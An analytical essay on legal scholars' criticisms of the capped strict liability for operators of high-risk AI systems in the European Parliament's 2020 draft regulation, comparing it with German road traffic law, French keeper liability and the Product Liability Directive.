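# Legal scholars' critiques of capped strict liability in the European Parliament's 2020 AI proposal

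## What the Parliament proposed and why it set caps

In its resolution of 20 October 2020, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a common EU law on compensation for harm from artificial intelligence (AI). The Parliament could not enact such a law itself, but it annexed a complete draft Regulation to show what it wanted. Under the draft, whoever runs a high-risk AI system would have to compensate victims even after taking every precaution. Compensation would be capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some immaterial harm, however large the loss.

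Scholars of tort law, the law of compensation for harm outside contract, soon objected to the caps. Gerhard Wagner of Humboldt University in Berlin made the fullest case against them. The critics doubted that victims would receive enough compensation, that the caps would fit with national law and EU product liability law, and that operators with limited liability would take enough care.

### Fault-based and strict liability

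In Europe, victims ordinarily seek compensation under fault-based liability, which makes people liable only for harm that results from their failure to take due care. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), the victim must usually prove the damage, the other person's fault, and a causal link between the two. Under strict liability, a person must compensate the victim whether or not they were careless, so the victim normally has to show only that the risk in question led to the harm. Lawmakers reserve strict liability for particular sources of danger, such as motor vehicles, aircraft and nuclear plants, and usually justify it by arguing that the liable person benefits from exposing the public to the risk.

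The Commission's officials use a road accident to show how one event can give rise to several kinds of liability claim. The victim may have a fault-based claim against a careless driver and a strict liability claim against the vehicle's owner. If the vehicle had a defect, the victim may also have a claim against its manufacturer under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, the EU law then in force on liability for defective products.

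AI makes fault harder to prove. Suppose a delivery robot swerves into a pedestrian and breaks her leg. She can prove the injury but may be unable to find out whether the cause was the robot's code, its training data, a recent update or the way its owner used it. The European Parliament feared that, because such systems are opaque and many people are involved in them, finding the cause could be extremely expensive or even impossible, and that some victims would receive no compensation.

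The Parliament also named two aims of liability law in the first recital of its resolution, one of the statements of reasons that precede the operative text. Liability entitles an injured person to compensation, and it gives people an economic incentive to avoid causing harm or to "price into their behaviour" the risk of having to pay. A cap affects both aims because the victim, not the operator, bears any loss above it.

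### How the draft Regulation would work

The draft Regulation defines a high-risk AI system as an autonomous system with significant potential to cause harm at random, beyond what people can reasonably expect. Article 4 makes the operator of such a system strictly liable if the system is listed in an annex. The operator cannot escape liability by proving due diligence or by arguing that the system acted autonomously, but force majeure, an overwhelming outside event, is a defence. Under Article 10, the operator owes nothing if the victim, or someone for whom the victim is responsible, was solely to blame, and owes less if they were partly to blame. The Parliament left the annex empty, so nobody would have been strictly liable under the draft until the Commission filled it. The Commission was also to review the annex at least every six months.

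Under Article 8, operators of all other AI systems would be liable only if they were at fault, but the law would presume fault unless they proved otherwise. They could do so by proving either that the system started up without their knowledge although they had taken all reasonable precautions, or that they were diligent in choosing a suitable system, putting it into operation properly, monitoring it and installing the available updates. Article 9 leaves the amount of compensation in these cases to national law, so the caps would protect only the operators of high-risk systems, which the Parliament considered the most dangerous.

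The proposal defines two kinds of operator. The frontend operator has some control over the risk of running the system and benefits from its operation, such as a company that sends out delivery robots. The backend operator continuously defines the system's features, supplies data and essential support, and is often the manufacturer. Backend operators count as operators under the proposal only if the 1985 Product Liability Directive does not cover them. If a system has several operators, each is liable to the victim for the full amount, and they then divide the cost according to how much control each had.

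Article 4(4) requires operators of high-risk systems to carry liability insurance. The Parliament modelled this requirement on compulsory motor insurance. The cover must be adequate for the amounts in Articles 5 and 6, so the caps also determine how much insurance operators must buy.

Article 5 caps compensation at €2 million for death and for harm to health or physical integrity, and at €1 million for property damage and for "significant immaterial harm that results in a verifiable economic loss". Article 6 lists medical treatment, lost earnings, increased needs, funeral costs and maintenance for dependants as compensable, but does not list pain and suffering. Article 6(2) places compensation for non-fatal injuries under the €1 million cap, although Article 5 puts them under the €2 million cap. This is probably a drafting slip.

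Article 5(2) applies when the combined compensation for several people hurt in the same accident exceeds the maximum. It reduces each payment by the same proportion so that the total equals the maximum, a method known as pro-rata reduction. If a driverless bus injures ten passers-by and each loses €1 million, the operator owes €2 million of the €10 million total, and each victim receives €200,000.

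That result is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 5(1), which sets the €2 million maximum for harm to "an affected person" and so suggests that each victim has a separate maximum. On that reading, all ten passers-by would recover in full. But Article 5(2) expressly limits the combined sum for several victims of the same operation, and it would have almost no effect if the maximum applied to each of them separately. The history of the text explains how the two provisions became inconsistent.

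### From €10 million to €2 million

The first version came from Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat and the rapporteur, or member in charge of the file. His *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on a Civil liability regime*, dated 4 May 2020, proposed caps of €10 million for death and injury and €2 million for property damage. Each was clearly a total for "one or several persons" harmed in the same operation of the same system. Between May and October, the cap for death and injury fell by four fifths and the property cap fell by half, while the property cap was expanded to cover a wider range of losses.

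| | Voss's draft, May 2020 | Adopted text, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | €10 million for all victims of one operation | €2 million for "an affected person", with pro-rata reduction if there are several |
| Property damage | €2 million for all victims of one operation | €1 million, with the same reduction |
| Immaterial harm | No compensation | Within the €1 million, if it causes a verifiable economic loss |
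| Who is liable | The "deployer", roughly the later frontend operator | Frontend operators and some backend operators |
| High-risk list | Drones, highly automated vehicles, traffic management systems, autonomous robots, cleaning machines for public places | Empty |

The lower figures appear in amendments by Javier Nart, a Spanish member of the liberal Renew Europe group. Parltrack, a website that republishes the Parliament's records, compiled them in *81 Amendments of Javier NART related to 2020/2014(INL)*. Amendment 345 replaced ten million with two million, and amendment 350 replaced two million with one million. The compilation includes no reason for either figure. The adopted resolution contains no calculation behind the caps, and Voss had offered none for the higher ones.

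Nart's other amendments suggest a reason for his figures. Voss had been confident that insurers would develop whatever cover operators needed. Nart proposed saying instead that a lack of data made new insurance products difficult to devise, and that someone should investigate "how and under which conditions liability is insurable". The Parliament adopted both points almost as Nart had worded them. Doubt that insurers could price the risk would have given him an obvious motive to reduce it, though this is an inference from the amendments he proposed alongside the figures.

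The mismatch in Article 5 also dates from this stage. Nart kept Voss's wording, which set a total for one or several persons, but wrote in the accompanying recital that the cap concerned "the damage of a single person". In the final text, Article 5(1) follows the recital, referring to one affected person and no longer to a "total" amount. The drafters did not revise Article 5(2) to match, so it still refers, as it did in May, to the "maximum total amounts" in the first paragraph.

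Other members wanted to go the opposite way. Evelyne Gebhardt, who negotiated for the Social Democrats, proposed replacing both caps and the pro-rata rule with "full compensation for damages", according to Parltrack's *Activities of Evelyne GEBHARDT related to 2020/2014(INL)*. Gebhardt also proposed dropping the high-risk category, on the ground that a system that has caused damage has already proved risky, and making the backend operator strictly liable whenever the frontend operator was not at fault. Emmanuel Maurel, the negotiator for the Left group, kept the €10 million figure but wanted the resolution to state that full compensation obliges developers and producers to give more attention to security, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Emmanuel MAUREL related to 2020/2014(INL)*. Maurel put this incentive argument to the committee months before the vote, and economists of tort law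 later used it against the caps.

The Legal Affairs Committee settled these differences through compromise amendments that kept the low figures. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that the committee had approved the amendments in the same week as the report.

### The Parliament's reasons

The Parliament defended the caps most directly in recital 16. It argued that the ceiling should be significantly lower than the one in the 1985 Product Liability Directive because the draft Regulation concerns harm to a single person from a single operation, whereas the Directive concerns a number of products or even a whole product line with the same defect. This makes sense because a manufacturer that installs faulty braking software in 50,000 cars may face thousands of claims, while the operator of one car on one journey will usually face a handful.

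The argument supports a gap between the two ceilings but not a particular size for it. Voss had used it, in nearly the same words, to defend a cap five times as high. It also depends on single operations hurting few people, and the Parliament's own account of high risk suggests otherwise. In recital 12 the Parliament expected most claims to arise where a system operates in a public space and "exposes many persons to a risk", and in recital 13 it made the number of people affected one of the measures of severity. A system that could injure a crowd is therefore a strong candidate for the high-risk list, and a €2 million total is most likely to fall short for such a system.

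A second reason for the caps is legal custom. The Parliament wanted the draft Regulation to set compensation amounts "in line with strict liability systems of the Member States". Some national laws, including German road traffic law, cap strict liability. The idea is that the victim no longer has to prove fault and, in return, the liable person's liability is limited.

Insurers price a risk from past claims, and for autonomous systems there were hardly any. The European Parliament acknowledged this and warned that uncertainty should not make premiums "prohibitively high and thereby an obstacle to research and innovation". It never wrote that the caps were meant to keep premiums down, but the connection is easy to infer. With a cap, an insurer that cannot estimate how often accidents will happen at least knows the most that any one of them will cost. In a committee-stage amendment in Parltrack's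 file on the procedure, a member of the Internal Market Committee had suggested limiting damages in no-fault claims because the effects of AI products are unforeseeable, and leaving insurance rules to deal with the excess.

The Parliament worried most about small firms. It described liability as a financial risk that affects whether small companies and start-ups can raise capital, do research and bring products to market, and it called for a "strictly proportionate approach" to them. Yet the proposed caps did not vary with the size of the firm, so a multinational with ten thousand vehicles would have had the same limit per operation as a start-up with one.

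The Parliament saw drawbacks in the caps. In the same recital that asks for proportionate treatment of small firms, it insisted that victims need a right to "full compensation", a sentence that also began as one of Nart's amendments. Elsewhere it promised people the same level of protection whether or not AI was involved in their injury. For disasters in which losses significantly exceeded the caps, it would encourage member states to set up special compensation funds for a limited period. Member states would have had no duty to do so, and the Parliament ruled out a publicly funded scheme at EU level, so a victim in a country that chose not to act would have had no fund to turn to.

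### What became of the proposal

Members adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary of the vote. The resolution had little legal effect because a request of this kind does not bind the Commission to propose the text the Parliament has drafted.

The Commission instead proposed an AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022 that kept fault-based liability and made it easier for victims to prove their case. One of the three options in its impact assessment was strict liability for AI uses with a specific risk profile, possibly with compulsory insurance. The Commission preferred to ease the burden of proof first and reconsider strict liability in a later review.

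That review never took place. In September 2024 the Parliament's own research service recommended a broader directive that included strict liability, as reported in Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Some members of the Parliament protested, but on 20 May 2025 the Internal Market Committee voted 32 to 15 for a draft opinion rejecting the directive, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*.

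## Whether victims would be left short: comparison with existing compensation rules

In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Wagner (2021) called the proposed caps "far too low" and compared them with the limits that German law already set for road accidents, including accidents with automated cars.

### German road traffic law as a yardstick

In Germany, the keeper of a motor vehicle, usually its owner, is liable without fault for harm the vehicle causes in operation. Only force majeure excuses the keeper, and a technical defect or automation error does not normally qualify, according to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2026). A pedestrian injured by a self-driving car in Germany therefore already has the kind of claim the draft Regulation was meant to create.

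Section 12 of the German Road Traffic Act caps this liability at €5 million for all deaths and injuries from one event. If the harm results from the use of an automated driving function, the cap is €10 million, five times the figure in the draft Regulation. For property damage, the German cap is €1 million, or €2 million if an automated driving function was involved, against €1 million in the draft.

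The German figures still apply. A 2021 reform allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas and extended the €10 million cap to them. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages report that the federal government introduced a bill in February 2026 to merge the Act's terms "highly" and "fully" automated driving into one, but this merger only changes the wording.

Automated driving is a good reason for a higher cap, because the victim depends more heavily on the keeper. German law presumes that the driver was at fault, but the driver can rebut the presumption by proving due care, which is easier when software was steering. The Parliament was also worried that nobody's fault might be provable, yet it chose a cap lower than even the one Germany applies to ordinary cars.

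The Parliament itself chose the comparison with cars, although they may be a poor yardstick for AI in general. Recital 10 of the draft likens the operator's control over risk to that of a car owner, and the insurance duty follows the motor insurance model. The comparison is weaker for machines such as delivery robots, where many victims would otherwise have to prove fault. A capped claim could be worth much more to these victims than an uncapped one that fails in court.

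The Parliament's appeal to national legal custom, which includes these German caps, is a fair answer to the objection that every cap is illegitimate, but it does not address Wagner's objection to the amount of the proposed caps.

### Four victims of one crash

Suppose a self-driving car hits four pedestrians and each suffers a loss of €1.5 million, €6 million in all. An individual loss of that size is realistic for a young person with severe injuries, because care costing €40,000 a year for forty years comes to €1.6 million before any discount for early payment.

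As a formula, the pro-rata reduction in Article 5(2) is:

payment = victim's loss × (cap ÷ total loss)

With a cap of €2 million, each pedestrian receives €1.5 million × (2 ÷ 6), or €500,000, and bears the other €1 million. German law uses the same proportional method, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from the size of the cap.

| Rule | Maximum for the whole crash | Each victim receives | Each victim's shortfall |
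|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Regulation, one shared cap | €2 million | €500,000 | €1 million |
| German cap for ordinary driving | €5 million | €1.25 million | €250,000 |
| German cap for automated driving | €10 million | €1.5 million | None |
| Voss's original draft | €10 million | €1.5 million | None |
| Draft Regulation, one cap per victim | €8 million | €1.5 million | None |

Under a shared cap of €2 million, what a victim receives depends on how many other people the car hit. One pedestrian with a €1.5 million loss would recover all of it. Two with the same loss each would receive €1 million apiece, and eight would receive €250,000 apiece.

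A single victim's loss can also exceed the cap. Someone who needs care costing €60,000 a year for fifty years has a loss of €3 million before discounting and would recover at most two thirds of that under the draft.

### One cap per victim or one per accident

The last row of the table follows from the mismatch within Article 5. If the €2 million cap applies to each "affected person", as Article 5(1)(a) and recital 16 suggest, all four pedestrians recover in full, and only a victim whose own loss exceeded €2 million would be left short. The draft would then sometimes allow more compensation than German law. Three victims could claim up to €6 million in total, more than the ordinary German cap, and six could claim up to €12 million, more than the German cap for automated driving.

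Much of Wagner's comparison therefore depends on the shared reading. That reading is the stronger one, because Article 5(2) would otherwise have almost no purpose. Recital 22 also supports it by referring to possible "collective damages" far above the caps. Recital 16 refers to a single person, but courts use recitals to interpret an EU law's articles, not to override them.

Article 6(2) puts non-fatal injuries under the €1 million cap, apparently by mistake. Taken literally, this would leave the four pedestrians with €250,000 each if they shared the cap and €1 million each if they did not, so they would not be fully compensated in either case.

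A court would have good reason to treat the reference as a mistake. Article 5(1)(a) expressly puts harm to health and physical integrity under the €2 million cap, and those words would have no effect if Article 6(2) removed the same injuries from that cap. The result would also be perverse, since a survivor who needs decades of care often has a larger financial loss than the dependants of someone who died.

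### Losses excluded before the caps apply

The caps affect only serious accidents, but the list of recoverable losses in Article 6 affects every claim. Wagner reads the list as excluding all non-pecuniary loss, including bereavement damages, which some legal systems award to close relatives for their grief.

On this reading, a pedestrian whose leg is broken by a delivery robot recovers her medical bills and lost wages but nothing for months of pain. If an AI system kills a small child, the operator owes the cost of any medical treatment and the funeral. Article 6(1) also provides maintenance for anyone the deceased had a legal duty to support, but a small child has no such dependants, so the parents receive nothing for their loss. The German Road Traffic Act, by contrast, allows compensation for pain and, since 2017, a payment to close relatives of a person killed.

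Galbois-Lehalle (2021), in *AI and Civil Liability*, was more hopeful. She accepted that the draft seems to exclude purely moral damage, such as psychological distress, lost enjoyment of life, or anxiety after exposure to a danger, but she hoped that courts would treat pain and disfigurement from a physical injury as part of the harm to health.

The wording gives her some support where the victim survives. Under Article 6(2), compensation for injury "shall include" medical costs and lost earnings, which leaves room for other items. Article 6(1) is stricter, because compensation after a death "shall be calculated based on" the listed financial losses. A survivor could therefore argue for compensation for pain, but the heirs of someone who died after weeks of suffering would have a much weaker case.

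Wagner's reading fits better with the European Parliament's stated aims. In Principle 8 of the annex, the Parliament favours including significant immaterial harm only if the victim suffers a "verifiable, economic loss". It presented this as a provisional view and asked the Commission to study how national laws compensate immaterial harm.

Wagner also objected that requiring immaterial harm to result in a verifiable economic loss is a contradiction in terms. Lawyers ordinarily use "immaterial harm" for harm that has no market price, whereas a verifiable economic loss is pecuniary.

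Sousa Antunes (2021), in *A responsabilidade civil aplicável à inteligência artificial*, made sense of the phrase by taking "immaterial" to describe the interest violated and "economic loss" to describe the consequence. The interest might be a personality right, which protects things like privacy and reputation, or an intangible asset such as data. Suppose a security robot wrongly identifies a shop assistant as a thief and her employer dismisses her. She has suffered immaterial harm to her reputation, which has led to an economic loss in wages.

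This makes the provision coherent but not very generous. The shop assistant could claim her lost wages but nothing for the humiliation, and a customer who faced the same accusation but lost no money could claim nothing. Sousa Antunes found it incomprehensible that protection of personality rights would depend on financial consequences. He contrasted the draft with the *Principles of European Tort Law*, a model code by European scholars, which allows compensation for non-pecuniary loss, especially after personal injury or an attack on dignity or liberty.

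Recital 16 would further disadvantage people with little income because it suggests calculating economic loss from average past revenues. That method suits an established business but could leave a student or a carer unable to show much loss.

### Full compensation and equal protection

Galbois-Lehalle also objected to the caps on principle. She considered them contrary to the "universal principle of full compensation", under which damages should, as far as money can, put victims back in the position they were in before the harm. French law applies this principle to road accidents and sets no ceiling on what an injured pedestrian can recover.

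Calling full compensation a "universal" principle is too strong, because legislatures depart from it when they impose liability without fault, as the German caps show. Someone who thinks it fair to cap compensation in exchange for liability without fault will not be persuaded by a principle that rules out that exchange from the start.

The cap is harder to reconcile with recital 5 of the Parliament's own draft, which gives victims a right to "full compensation for the harm or damage that they have suffered". The recital measures compensation against the harm suffered, and a pedestrian who receives €500,000 for a €1.5 million loss has not been fully compensated in that sense. Despite this wording, a defender might reply that "full" means everything the Regulation allows, as it does in Article 12(1), which refers to a victim who has received "in full" any compensation due under the Regulation.

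In recital J of its resolution and principle 7 of the annex, the European Parliament promised victims equal protection whether or not AI was involved. The caps are consistent with that promise only if the draft would have left national law on self-driving cars in place, which is a separate question about the text. If the draft had replaced national law, a pedestrian in France would have had an unlimited claim after a collision with an ordinary car but a capped one after a collision with a driverless car. In Germany, the maximum shared by all victims of a self-driving car accident would have fallen from €10 million to €2 million.

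Sousa Antunes also relied on equal treatment, though mainly to challenge a different part of the draft, which reserved strict liability for high-risk systems. He argued that the Parliament could not promise the same protection for the same injuries and also make this distinction. Motor liability does not distinguish between new and old cars, or between skilled and novice drivers. He thought the Parliament had let its concern for emerging AI businesses outweigh these parallels.

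### Collective harm and compensation funds

Sousa Antunes was less hostile to the caps themselves than Wagner or Galbois-Lehalle were. He accepted maximum amounts as a natural condition of compulsory insurance, but objected that the Parliament had sized them for individual injuries, although its own criteria for high risk include the number of people affected. He gave the example of cyberattacks on systems that control road or air traffic, or that supply water, electricity or health care.

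He suggested limits that rise with the expected number of victims. Portuguese law already sets different maximums for road accidents involving individual and collective transport. For paid passenger transport, German law adds €600,000 to the cap for each passenger killed or injured beyond the eighth. If a driverless bus in commercial service injured twenty passengers, the German cap would be €17.2 million, while the draft's shared cap would still be €2 million.

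Many victims could be ineligible for the special compensation fund that recital 22 encourages, even in a country that set one up. The recital is about exceptional cases in which losses "significantly" exceed the caps, such as events causing collective damage. The four pedestrians might qualify, since their losses are three times the cap, but a government could reasonably regard a crash with four victims as an ordinary road accident. A single victim with a loss of €2.3 million would have an even weaker case.

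Sousa Antunes recalled that the Parliament had considered a larger role for such funds in its 2017 resolution on robotics. The Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether manufacturers, programmers, owners and users should benefit from limited liability if they paid into a compensation fund or jointly took out insurance. The money could have come from a single fee when a robot went on the market or from regular payments during its life. The 2020 draft kept limited liability and made insurance compulsory, but operators had to insure only up to the caps and did not have to pay into any fund for losses above them.

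Sousa Antunes wanted to go further than the 2017 proposal. He argued that victims of high-risk systems should receive a social benefit from the social security system or an independent fund, financed in either case by the operators of AI systems. Victims would not have to prove who was liable, and the businesses involved would settle the cost among themselves through ordinary liability law.

Such a fund would spare victims from tracing a fault through code, data and updates. It would not by itself guarantee full compensation, because a fund also needs rules on what it pays and enough money. Sousa Antunes proposed no level of benefits or contributions, so it is impossible to say whether the four pedestrians would receive more than under the German cap.

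### Minimum insurance instead of maximum liability

Wagner's alternative requires fewer changes. He proposed that EU law set the minimum amounts of insurance operators must carry and let member states require more. The European Parliament already had a model for this in the Motor Insurance Directive.

That directive, as amended in 2021, requires cover for personal injury of at least €6.45 million per accident, however many people are hurt, or €1.3 million per victim, as each member state chooses. The minimum for property damage is €1.3 million per accident. Under the per-accident minimum for personal injury, insurance would cover the whole €6 million that the four pedestrians lost. Under the per-victim minimum, it would cover €1.3 million each, leaving each pedestrian to claim the other €200,000 from the liable person.

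With an insurance minimum, victims can still claim losses above the insured amount from the operator, whereas a cap on liability removes that claim. This also weakens the argument that insurers need liability caps, because an insurer can limit its exposure by writing a maximum into the policy, and the operator can remain liable for the rest.

How much a victim can collect on the remaining claim depends on the operator's finances. A start-up with one delivery robot and little money may be unable to pay anything beyond its insurance, and a large judgment could bankrupt it, which the Parliament wanted to avoid for small firms. But the same rule would let victims recover in full from a multinational that can afford to pay, whereas under the draft's caps they would bear any loss above the cap themselves.

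Minimum sums would also give up some of the full harmonisation the Parliament had asked for, under which operators would face the same rules throughout the EU. Under Wagner's proposal, a robot company's insurance costs and liability could differ between Portugal and Germany. Motor insurers already handle such differences, so AI insurers could probably manage them too, though they would have far less claims data with which to price them.

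## How the caps fit with national tort law and product liability: a reading of the text

A cap matters less to victims who can claim the rest of their loss on another legal ground, as they often can in Germany. The German road traffic caps limit what a vehicle's keeper owes without fault, but a keeper who carelessly ignored worn brakes is also liable under general tort law, which sets no maximum. The German Road Traffic Act expressly preserves that claim. The draft Regulation has no such provision for general tort law, and its articles on competing claims support different conclusions about whether the claim remains available.

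### Claims for loss above the cap

Under Article 2(3), a victim may still bring other claims against the operator that arise from a contract or from rules on product liability, consumer protection, anti-discrimination, labour and environmental protection. The list omits general tort law, the usual basis for a claim by a stranger hit in the street, so a court could infer that the drafters meant to exclude it.

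Under Article 4(5), the Regulation prevails over national law "in the event of conflicting strict liability classification". Because this provision covers only strict liability, it does not clearly displace fault-based claims.

Wagner concluded that strict liability under the draft was "probably" exclusive, which would bar victims from adding a claim under national tort law, but he found the text unclear. He wanted the drafters to preserve national law expressly.

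The European Parliament's aim of full harmonisation, stated in recital 24, supports his reading, but other parts of the text count against it. Article 5 caps what an operator owes when held liable "under this Regulation", which leaves room for liability on other grounds. Principle 5 of the annex favours adjusting existing liability regimes over replacing them.

Exclusivity would also, oddly, cap an operator's liability for serious fault but not a user's. Under recital 11, a user who is not an operator may be liable under fault-based rules for contributing to the harm intentionally or through gross negligence. If a passenger covered a driverless taxi's sensors as a prank and the taxi hit a cyclist, the passenger could owe the cyclist's whole loss. A taxi company that knowingly sent out a car with broken sensors would owe at most €2 million for the same harm.

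It is also unclear what would have happened to national road traffic law if the Commission had listed self-driving cars as high-risk. German law and the draft both impose strict liability for such cars, so they arguably agree on the classification and differ only on the amount. On that view, Article 4(5) does not apply and the higher German cap could survive. But Article 2(3) does not mention road traffic law either, and if the draft was exclusive, victims of self-driving cars would have lost the German claim. The Parliament would then have broken its promise of equal protection with and without AI.

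Even if fault claims survived, they would help only some victims. The draft presumes fault only for ordinary AI systems, so a person injured by a high-risk system would have to prove the operator's carelessness under national rules to recover more than the cap. Strict liability was meant to remove that difficulty. Whether fault claims survive would also affect how much care operators take.

Victims could still sue the manufacturer if it was a separate company from the operator. Article 1 confines the draft to claims against operators, and recital 9 leaves claims against producers to the 1985 Product Liability Directive. A victim who could prove a defect might therefore recover the loss above the cap from the manufacturer.

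### Lower compensation for harm from riskier systems

Galbois-Lehalle noticed that the caps could leave people worse off when the system that injured them was more dangerous. Article 9 leaves compensation for harm from ordinary AI systems to national law, which is generous to victims in countries such as France and Belgium. Someone injured by an ordinary system there could recover losses that would go uncompensated if a high-risk system had caused them. She argued that an operator would face less liability risk by running a system that the law considered high-risk.

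Suppose an AI system injures a French pedestrian, causing her €3 million in losses. If the system is not on the high-risk list and its operator is liable, she recovers the full amount plus compensation for her pain. If it is on the list, she recovers at most €2 million and probably nothing for pain.

The comparison assumes that the operator of the ordinary system is liable, which requires fault. The draft presumes fault, but the operator can rebut the presumption, in which case the victim may receive nothing. A victim of a high-risk system does not run that risk. Counting only financial loss, and assuming that the strict liability claim always succeeds, the claim against the ordinary operator is worth more on average when:

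chance that the operator is liable > cap ÷ loss

That chance must exceed two thirds for a loss of €3 million, but only one fifth for a combined loss of €10 million. For losses below €2 million, the capped claim is always at least as good, so the inversion mainly affects serious accidents.

Operators could often rebut the presumption of fault. Under recital 18, a court would presume that an operator took due care in choosing a system if the system was certified, and in maintaining it if the operator installed every available update. But the operator would have to prove diligence on every point listed in Article 8(2)(b). On a literal reading, an operator that missed one update could not use this defence even if the update had nothing to do with the accident.

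Fault largely fails to justify unlimited liability in hacking cases. Under Article 8(3), the operator of an ordinary system must pay for harm caused by someone who tampered with it if that person cannot be found or has no money. The provision appears to apply even to an operator that took every precaution. If a hacker cannot be traced, the operator of an ordinary system could therefore face unlimited liability without fault, while the cap would protect the operator of a high-risk system.

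In its resolution, the Parliament also suggested that the Commission could add a system to the high-risk list retroactively, from the first proven incident that caused serious harm. This would help victims who could not have overcome an operator's defence. But listing the system might reduce a victim's strong fault claim from €3 million to €2 million. Galbois-Lehalle pointed out that the draft Regulation omitted the related proposal to impose strict liability on unlisted systems after repeated serious incidents, and that nobody had explained how many incidents would count as repeated.

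### French liability for things in one's keeping

The inversion would be sharpest in France. Under Article 1242 of the French Civil Code, as the courts interpret it, people are liable without fault for harm caused by things in their keeping. The keeper is whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing. The law allows a defence of force majeure but does not cap liability.

*Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (Wagner, 2022) argues that French law comes close to a general rule of strict liability for objects, which clearly covers digital systems with a physical form. If a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg in Lyon, she can therefore claim full compensation from its keeper without proving carelessness. The rule is less useful against software with no physical form. German law, by contrast, imposes strict liability only for specified dangers.

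Wagner worried that the draft would block stricter national rules of this kind. If the draft was exclusive and the robot was on the high-risk list, Article 4 would replace the pedestrian's unlimited French claim with a capped strict liability claim. She would lose money under a law meant to protect victims of AI and would gain very little, because French law already did not require her to prove fault.

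Recital 17 partly answers this concern for ordinary systems. It keeps them under fault-based liability "unless stricter national laws and consumer protection legislation is in force", which would preserve the French rule. But Article 8(1) makes their operators subject to fault-based liability without that exception. Article 4(5) might also apply, since French law would impose strict liability for the robot and the draft would not. However, that provision is in the chapter on high-risk systems, so a court could reasonably confine it to them and follow the recital.

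This would preserve French law for ordinary robots but make the inversion worse. A pedestrian hit by either kind of robot could claim without proving fault, but the claim would be capped only if the robot was high-risk. The usual defence of the draft, that victims accept a cap in exchange for not having to prove fault, would not work because French victims of ordinary robots would not have to prove it either.

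### A carmaker with its own robotaxis

The draft is even harder to follow when one company both makes and runs an AI system. Suppose a carmaker builds and operates a fleet of driverless taxis. One taxi has a software defect and hits four pedestrians, who lose €1.5 million each.

The carmaker is both the frontend operator of the taxis and their producer. Under Article 11, the Regulation "shall prevail over the Product Liability Directive" in this situation. Yet Article 2(3) preserves product liability claims against operators. If Article 11 displaces those claims, the pedestrians must share €2 million even if they can prove the defect. If it does not, they can recover the other €4 million under product liability law.

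| Who runs the taxis | Paid by the operator under the draft | Paid by the carmaker for the proven defect | Each pedestrian receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate taxi company | €2 million | €4 million | €1.5 million |
| The carmaker, if product claims survive | €2 million | €4 million | €1.5 million |
| The carmaker, if the draft displaces product claims | €2 million | Nothing | €500,000 |

The table assumes that the cap covers all four victims together. On the last reading, each pedestrian would lose €1 million only because the carmaker ran the fleet itself instead of selling the cars to a taxi company. A court could avoid this result by taking "prevail" to mean that the Regulation applies first and product liability covers what remains, though the wording does not make this clear.

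Article 11 contains a further conflict. The Directive applies to a backend operator that is also a producer. The carmaker might also maintain the taxis' software, while another company supplies map data and counts as a second operator. As a producer, the carmaker would then come under the Regulation in its role as frontend operator and under the Directive in its role as backend operator. Recital 10 resolves the conflict only where there is a single operator, in which case the Regulation prevails.

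Scholars also disagreed about manufacturers that are only backend operators. Wagner thought the Directive excluded claims against them under the draft, and he recorded that Herbert Zech thought it only had to be applied first. If a victim cannot prove a defect, the claim against the manufacturer fails on Wagner's reading, but on Zech's the victim might still have a capped claim under the draft. Zech (2022), in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability for the operation*, concluded that the responsibility of manufacturers was "not conclusively clarified".

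Wagner expected firms to respond by putting the fleet in a subsidiary. The subsidiary would be the frontend operator, and the parent, as producer, would be liable under the Directive. The parent's assets would be safe from claims that did not involve a defect, and the subsidiary would need insurance only up to the draft's caps.

How attractive this would be depends on what Article 11 means. If product claims survive even when the carmaker runs the fleet itself, setting up a subsidiary protects the parent company and the carmaker gives up little. If the Regulation displaces those claims, setting up a subsidiary brings back unlimited claims for defects. Either way, the group's legal structure would affect the pedestrians' compensation, although they had no say in it.

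### Manufacturers or operators

Wagner's larger objection was that the Parliament had chosen the wrong people to hold strictly liable. The manufacturer's software, rather than a driver, controls an autonomous car's speed and direction, so the former driver has no more influence than a passenger on a bus. Wagner wanted to tighten manufacturers' liability through the Product Liability Directive because manufacturers design the system, can improve it through updates, and need a financial reason to do so.

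Wagner accepted that operators could reduce accidents by using their systems less, but thought manufacturers could achieve the same effect by charging according to use, as motor insurers already do. Operators would remain liable for their own carelessness and under existing strict liability rules, such as those for car keepers. When the Commission turned its attention to manufacturers in 2022, he welcomed the change "emphatically and without reservations".

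The bus passenger is a good comparison for someone riding in a driverless car but a poor one for a company with a thousand robotaxis. The company decides where the taxis run, whether they go out in snow, how often mechanics clean the sensors and how many people supervise the fleet remotely. The draft defined frontend operators by their control over the risk, so it would not have covered a mere passenger. Wagner's argument is stronger for a private owner who buys a self-driving car and can do little except install updates and maintain it.

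In paragraph 8 of its resolution, the Parliament asked the Commission to revise the 1985 Product Liability Directive so that "producer" included developers, programmers, service providers and backend operators. This would have moved most backend operators from the draft's capped regime to product liability, leaving the caps to protect mainly frontend operators.

In *Liability for AI* (2021), Zech agreed that automation shifts control from users to manufacturers and that liability should follow control. But he doubted that product liability was strict, and regarded it as negligence liability in practice because the victim must prove a defect. He preferred true strict liability for new technologies, since manufacturers and operators know more about the risks than courts do and strict liability would give them a reason to learn more.

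Zech was also more favourable to caps than Wagner. He argued that maximum amounts make strict liability insurable and help users of a technology calculate their risk, which reduces unnecessary deterrence. This is a reason to have a cap, but not to prefer €2 million to €10 million, because a higher limit is just as definite and insurers already cover larger sums for cars.

### The supposed ceiling in the 1985 Directive

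The draft justified its caps in Recital 16 by comparing them with the "ceiling" in the 1985 Directive, while Galbois-Lehalle wrote that product liability had no ceiling, but both statements need correction.

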